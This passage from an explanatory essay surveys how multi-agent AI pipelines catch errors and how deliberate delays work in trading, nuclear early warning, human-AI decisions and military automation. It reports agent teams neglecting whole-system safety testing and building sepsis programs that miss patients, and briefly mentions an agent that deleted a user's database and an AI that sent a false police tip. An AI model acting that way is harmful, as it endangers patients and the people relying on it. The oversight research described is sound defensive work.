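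Access to the task also changes how to read an earlier finding about planners. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studied chains in which a planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked it out and a critic revised it. Barrak reports that the vast majority of unrepaired failures began with the planner. This is partly because, when all three agents get a hard question wrong, the scoring rule counts the failure as the planner's, since it went first.

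Barrak's figures also show that later agents repaired many of the planner's errors. GPT-4o, as the planner, gave a wrong answer in 213 of 526 attempts at exam questions. Only about 84 of the final answers in those chains were wrong, so the executor and critic, which could both see the question, must have repaired at least 129. Barrak also found that structured handovers with a record of each stage's answer often improved accuracy, by as much as 36 points in one case. Chains with these handovers cost two to three times as much as a single model and took roughly eight to ten times as long.

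### Teams that check less

Agents can also let an error through even when they have all the information they need to find it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a balance between them.

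Teams of agents using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, built programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those built by single agents. Of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test, the teams' programs missed about 16 or 17 more on average. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and at most five for the two least capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A team's safety is therefore hard to predict from its model's capability or from how that model behaves alone.

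Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because someone else could act. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Each programmer could build its one part correctly without finding out how the whole program treated patients. Citigroup left a similar gap by testing its trading systems separately.

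These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, a result that could be due to chance. Even the stronger result does not prove that less testing caused the gap, because the researchers assigned the type of team at random but could not assign the behaviours.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required of the whole system and made one programmer responsible for meeting it, with the right to change any file. Averaged over the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 32 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team. A single agent did 24 points better than the ordinary team. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The document on its own had little effect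 on testing but seems to have made the agents more cautious.

Catching more cases is not always better, because a program that treats everyone misses no cases but costs $4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and used the single agent's choice as the standard, which is reasonable if the developer has trained that agent well.

### Voting on every step

When no trusted reference is available, a designer can put the same question to several agents and compare their answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

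A fresh agent proposes each move, seeing only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. Other agents answer the same question, and voting continues until one answer leads by k votes. Suppose that each vote is correct with probability p, and that all the wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. For every sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, there is a mirror image that ends with the right answer k ahead. The sequence that ends wrongly has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so its probability is smaller by a factor of

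((1 − p)/p)ᵏ.

When p is high, this is also very close to the chance that the vote picks the wrong move. The results for p = 0.99 follow.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that a million moves are all right | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

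Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes about a third more votes and increases the chance of a perfect run from 36% to 99%. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger for the same chance of a perfect run.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, requiring a lead of three votes for each move, and every move was correct. The run needed more than three million model calls, at least three times as many as without voting. Agents can vote on one move at the same time, but each move has to wait for the one before. At one second per round of voting, the puzzle would take about 12 days.

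The steps have to be tiny because votes can only be combined when answers match exactly. An agent that had to plan 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so a vote would rarely include two correct answers. A program also has to be able to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for a move in a puzzle and hard for a paragraph of a report.

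Voting also depends on errors being mostly independent. If an unusual position leads the model to choose the same wrong move 60% of the time, voting makes an error more likely. The wrong move wins 77% of the time when a three-vote lead is required, and 84% when a four-vote lead is required. One such position could spoil the whole run. Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 moves twice and found none that was wrong both times. In the full run, however, one move took 18 rounds to settle, and the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict. Discarding very long or badly formatted answers reduced these shared errors.

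The puzzle is an unusually favourable case because the researchers supplied the strategy and an ordinary program could have solved it. In the financial chain, ten Analysts who all received the Researcher's figure of $71.2 billion would agree that costs had risen by 8.3%.

### Checking only the steps that change something

Voting at every step puts as much effort into checking a harmless search as into checking a refund. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the steps that most need checking. They studied agents serving simulated airline and shop customers, and separated steps that change something, such as cancelling a booking, from steps that only gather information. Between 14% and 18% of the steps changed something.

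They then compared each run with a successful reference run. Each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the task. Extra or missing steps that only gathered information cut the odds by 1% to 19% each. If an agent normally succeeds 75% of the time, its odds are three to one, and cutting them by 90% lowers its success rate to about 23%.

These counts do not show where a mistake began. If an agent misreads a customer's record and then issues a refund it should not, only the refund appears as an extra change. The result is good evidence that changes are a useful place to stop errors, but weaker evidence that errors start there.

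SABER adds a check before each change. A second model reminds the agent of the relevant rules, describes the planned action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. SABER also removes less relevant parts of the conversation from the agent's context. The table gives success rates on a version of the test in which Cuadron and colleagues corrected faulty tasks.

| Model | Airline, without SABER | Airline, with SABER | Shop, without SABER | Shop, with SABER |
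|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

Qwen3 gained most, and Claude did slightly worse on the shop tasks. The airline test has only 50 tasks, each run three times, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. With Qwen3 on the airline tasks, reminders and confirmation each added about ten points, and about 20 together. On the shop tasks, success was about 81% with either one alone, higher than with the full system. Unlike confirmation, reminders take none of the user's time. On software repair, where only reminders were possible, success rose from 42.6% to 45.1%.

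SABER prompts the customer for confirmation about once every six turns. The second model also has to check whether each proposed action would change anything. Cuadron and colleagues describe the extra computing delay as marginal, but Claude Sonnet 4 played the customer in these tests and answered at once. A real customer might take minutes to reply, and might approve requests without reading them.

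Designers could combine SABER's selectivity with voting by holding votes only on steps that change something. Suppose a task has 100 steps, 16 of which change something, and each vote is 99% reliable. Voting on every step until one answer leads by three votes takes about 306 model calls. Voting only on the 16 changes, with one call for each other step, takes about 133. But if the agent misread a booking earlier, every voter may see the same wrong details and approve the wrong cancellation. Reading the booking again from the airline's database just before cancelling it would catch that mistake, and would usually take less computation than another round of votes.

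## Deliberate delay

Designers add deliberate delays to remove the reward for being fastest, to let better information arrive, and to give a person time to think. For example, asking a customer to confirm every cancellation slows an AI agent down even when nothing looks wrong. A useful delay can last less than a thousandth of a second on a stock exchange, or days before a deleted file is permanently erased.

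### Removing the reward for speed

When the price of S&P 500 futures changes in Chicago, the prices that traders have posted for related shares and funds are briefly out of date. Fast firms race to trade at the old prices before the traders who posted them can cancel. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in 2015 that the design of exchanges causes these races. An exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, so even if ten firms with identical equipment see the same news at the same instant, the one whose message is handled first takes the profit. Each firm therefore has a reason to spend money on being slightly faster. Traders who post prices expect to lose some races, so they charge everyone a little more to cover the losses.

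They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then trades them together at a single price. A firm gains nothing by arriving a few millionths of a second before its rivals in the same batch, so it has to offer a better price.

The US exchange IEX delays messages in both directions by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), as the law firm Katten explains. Delaying all traders equally does not change who comes first. The delay protects some waiting orders, which follow the best price on other exchanges, because IEX's own computer updates them without the delay. It can therefore correct an outdated price before a fast trader's order arrives.

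The races were hard to measure because ordinary market data leave out the losers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade or cancel for *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*. The records covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

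| Trading races in the 100 largest UK stocks | |
|---|---|
| Races per stock per day | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of trading volume | About 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |

Across the wider sample of 350 stocks, six firms won 82% of the races. In about 4% of races, small random delays in the exchange's computers let the winner succeed even though its message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, and that eliminating them would cut investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they pay to trade immediately, by 17%.

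Fortune (2016) reported that Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and BATS opposed IEX's application to become an exchange. Opponents argued that IEX's deliberate delay would create stale prices and opportunities for manipulation. A lobbyist for high-frequency traders called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". The SEC received 474 comments and approved the application in June 2016.

Both sides had interests to protect. Established exchanges sell fast connections and data, and Budish had proposed the remedy before he helped measure the problem. The London data make it hard to call the problem a "myth", but it costs any one investor only about half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Electronic trading has also made investing much cheaper overall.

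The effect of a delay also depends on which orders it slows. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha delayed only aggressive orders, which trade immediately against offers already waiting. Firms that had posted offers could watch other exchanges and cancel before a delayed order arrived, so a buyer might find an attractive offer gone. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) cites research that found liquidity fell after the exchange introduced this delay. By contrast, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed after the SEC approved IEX, and batch auctions improved liquidity in a laboratory market. The review also cites a theoretical argument that a random delay can encourage firms to invest more in speed.

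None of these delays would have given Knight's staff time to find their faulty server, but delays like these may help prevent errors indirectly. A firm that wins or loses races by 10 microseconds has a reason to remove a safety check that takes 20. With batches a tenth of a second long, that check would make the firm miss a batch only if the news arrived in the batch's last 20 microseconds, or about one time in 5,000. This benefit is plausible, but the studies measured trading costs, not mistakes.

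### Waiting for better information

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, judged that the alarm was false. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles, but the system showed only a handful, and radar had not confirmed the launch. According to RFE/RL, a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from cloud tops for a launch, and the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

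Much of the story comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. He told The Washington Post that he had "a funny feeling" in his gut. A press article in the National Security Archive says he then decided not to notify his superiors of what seemed to be a false report, while other accounts say he phoned them and told them the alarm was false.

Waiting was valuable because it allowed time for an independent check by radar. Ground radar can detect a distant missile only after it has risen above the horizon, some minutes after a satellite could detect its launch. Sunlight on clouds does not cause false alarms on radar, so each minute without a radar contact made it less likely that the attack was real. A second satellite of the same design might have repeated the error.

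The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is doubtful. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from the Russian research institute PIR Center, questions it. The system sent its alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more command levels would have assessed this one. Soviet strategy was also to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so the leadership would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. If so, the most important delay was part of the strategy. The country could wait because some of its missiles and submarines would survive a first strike. Petrov still deserves credit for a good decision under pressure, because he could not be sure how his superiors would react.

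Even if he did prevent a war, a single success is weak evidence for a general rule of waiting. Suppose a skilled officer recognizes 99% of false alarms. Someone tossing a coin would recognize about half, so one correct call only about doubles the odds that the officer was skilled rather than lucky. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right, but would have dismissed a real attack too. To judge a policy of waiting, we would need to know how it performs in both false alarms and real attacks, and nobody has observed it in a real attack.

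### Giving a person time to think

Experiments provide better evidence about ordinary decisions, because researchers can make some people wait and compare them with people who don't. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but identified the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, while others had to wait 30 seconds, give their own answer first, or click a button to see it.

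| When the AI was wrong | Followed its choice of ingredient | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Had to wait, answer first or click | 48% | 27% |
| Had no AI | Not applicable | 49% |

The three slower designs did not differ significantly, so the result does not show how much waiting alone contributed. They also did not improve accuracy across all the meals (57% compared with 56%). Based on these figures, people with the slower designs appear to have done slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. Participants also tended to dislike the designs that protected them best from the AI's errors.

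The timing of a pause seems to matter. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested two ten-second delays on people answering science questions. Participants gave their own answer, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. When they reported high trust in the AI, a pause after they saw the advice reduced their reliance on its wrong answers and improved their accuracy. When they reported low trust, a pause before the advice, with the message "The AI is thinking...", did not lead them to accept more of its correct answers.

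Each group had only about 30 people, and the pause depended on participants reporting their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from behaviour instead, but their methods were poor at detecting very high or low trust. A real system might therefore have to pause everyone, including people who are already careful.

A delay before an answer can also make the machine seem more thoughtful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot to start answering. Those who waited two seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful. But *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found no evidence that users gave answers more credit after longer waits, and *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020) found that slow responses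 reduced trust in algorithms' predictions. A designer who adds a delay to encourage scepticism should check that it doesn't make users less sceptical.

People also may not use the delay to think. In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote an essay about the four-day working week with a chatbot that at first gave guidance but would not write text for them. For one group, the chatbot could write text once the participant had stated a position and a supporting argument. For another, it could write text after a delay copied from someone in the first group. Of the 60 people in the second group who received this feature in time, only 22 had a position and an argument by then, and 16 had not written a word.

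All participants then looked for errors in AI-written passages without AI help. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but those who had to write first took 17.4 minutes, compared with 20.3 for those who only waited. This comparison is imperfect because Su and colleagues recruited the wait-only group later, and 14 of its members had no enforced wait because of a timer fault.

Delaying access to AI can do harm when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people had either 10 or 30 minutes to read conflicting documents and write a reasoned decision.

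| Average essay score | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AI only in the first third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| AI only in the final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| No AI | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had ten minutes, those who got the AI late scored half as much as those who got it early. When they had 30 minutes, those who got it late scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Late access gave no advantage over having no AI, except that people's arguments were less one-sided.

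### Delays for AI agents

An agent can usually work on something else while it waits, so a delay often holds up little work. A system could require a person's approval before an irreversible action. The experiments suggest that the person should first see the original record and say what they would do, then see the agent's request, and then wait briefly before the approval button works. A ten-second pause on each of 100 steps would add almost 17 minutes. If only 16 of those steps change anything, as in SABER's customer-service tasks, pausing only on those would add less than three minutes.

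An undo window lets the agent proceed but postpones the irreversible part. An email program might hold a message for a minute before sending it, or a database might keep deleted records for 30 days. Correct actions can then go ahead without approval, but the window helps only if someone notices a mistake before the window closes. If people notice half of all mistaken deletions within six hours, and half of the remainder in each further six hours, a one-hour window would catch about 11% of the mistakes and a 24-hour window about 94%. Jason Lemkin noticed his missing database quickly, but Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip. Even a month's delay would not have stopped that tip without better monitoring.

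In a staged release, a company applies a change to a few customers, waits, and then extends it to more. If a faulty update would harm one customer in 1,000, releasing it first to 10,000 of a million customers would harm about ten people instead of 1,000, provided the company notices the fault before extending the release. The trial has to include the conditions that cause the fault. Knight's problem was on the one server that its technician had missed, so a trial on an updated server would not have revealed it. A trial with a few customers' orders spread across all eight servers probably would have.

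### When waiting costs more than it saves

A delay is worthwhile if the expected loss it avoids is greater than the expected cost of waiting. Suppose an agent that guards a company's payment server detects a possible intruder and is about to shut the server down. One such alarm in ten is real. A needless shutdown costs $100,000 in lost sales, while a successful intruder would steal data worth $2 million. A person needs ten minutes to investigate, recognizes 80% of false alarms and never dismisses a real one.

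Waiting avoids an expected loss of

0.9 × 0.8 × $100,000 = $72,000.

If the intruder needs a full day to copy the data at a steady pace, ten minutes of theft costs about $13,900. Since only one alarm in ten is real, the expected cost of waiting is about $1,400, so the agent should wait. If the intruder needs 30 seconds, everything is gone before the person has finished. The expected cost is then

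0.1 × $2,000,000 = $200,000,

and the agent should shut the server down immediately. The two choices cost the same when the theft takes about 28 minutes.

Whether to wait also depends on how often alarms are real. Even when a theft takes only 30 seconds, waiting costs less on average if fewer than about 4% of alarms are real, because needless shutdowns then cost more in total than the occasional theft.

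A third option is often better than either. Suppose the agent can block outgoing data for ten minutes, at a cost of $2,000, while the person investigates. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, excluding the cost of interrupting service during a real attack.

| Response to an alarm | Theft takes a day | Theft takes 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | $90,000 | $90,000 |
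| Wait ten minutes for a person | $19,400 | $218,000 |
| Block data, then let a person decide | $19,800 | $19,800 |

The temporary block is slightly worse than waiting if the theft is slow, but it works whether the theft is slow or fast. The agent makes the quick, reversible decision, and a person makes the one that is harder to reverse. Missile defence rarely offers such a choice, because a Patriot crew with less than a minute to act cannot delay an incoming missile.

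### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, worries that automated forces will leave no time to think in war. He calls this a "flash war", by analogy with the Flash Crash. Each side automates because a slower force may lose. Rodriguez, summarizing an interview with Scharre for the 80,000 Hours podcast, quotes former US deputy defence secretary Bob Work, who asked how the US would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Rival systems then react to each other in ways that neither side could test beforehand, since enemies do not share their software. As Scharre points out in Foreign Policy (2018), regulators can halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such safeguard.

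If each side answers an attack with a larger one, they create a feedback loop. Diplomats might have weeks to intervene if each round took a day, but they would have almost no time if each round took a second.

A serious objection to the analogy between automated trading and war is that physical weapons act more slowly. A trading program can reverse its position in milliseconds, but missiles take minutes to arrive, ships take days to move, and both sides eventually run out of ammunition. The analogy fits cyberattacks better because they have fewer of these limits. Governments can also let machines defend a ship or a base while requiring humans to decide whether to widen a war. A local exchange of fire could still end before anyone reviewed it, but it would not have to become a general war.

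*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that fighting at machine speed could leave less room for the sustained thinking that helps countries step back from nuclear war, but it suggests that autonomous systems could also give leaders more time and make military communications more resilient. A government that can still reach its forces after an attack has less reason to order a hasty response. The Soviet strategy in 1983 shows that a country can build in a delay without a referee or its enemy's consent, if enough of its forces will survive an attack.

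The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania has proposed circuit breakers for military AI, modelled on the single-stock trading halts introduced after the Flash Crash. A military could, for example, set its own systems to suspend automated attacks after an unexpected burst of firing. But an enemy who learned the threshold might trigger the halt and then attack, so the breaker would have to leave close-range defences running.

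A pause that binds both sides is harder to arrange. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not agree on a waiting time or a way to stop automated forces. Each side in a mutual pause would need to verify within seconds that the other had stopped. An army that stopped firing first would have to trust its enemy to do the same, because armies have no equivalent of the regulator that stock exchanges can rely on.
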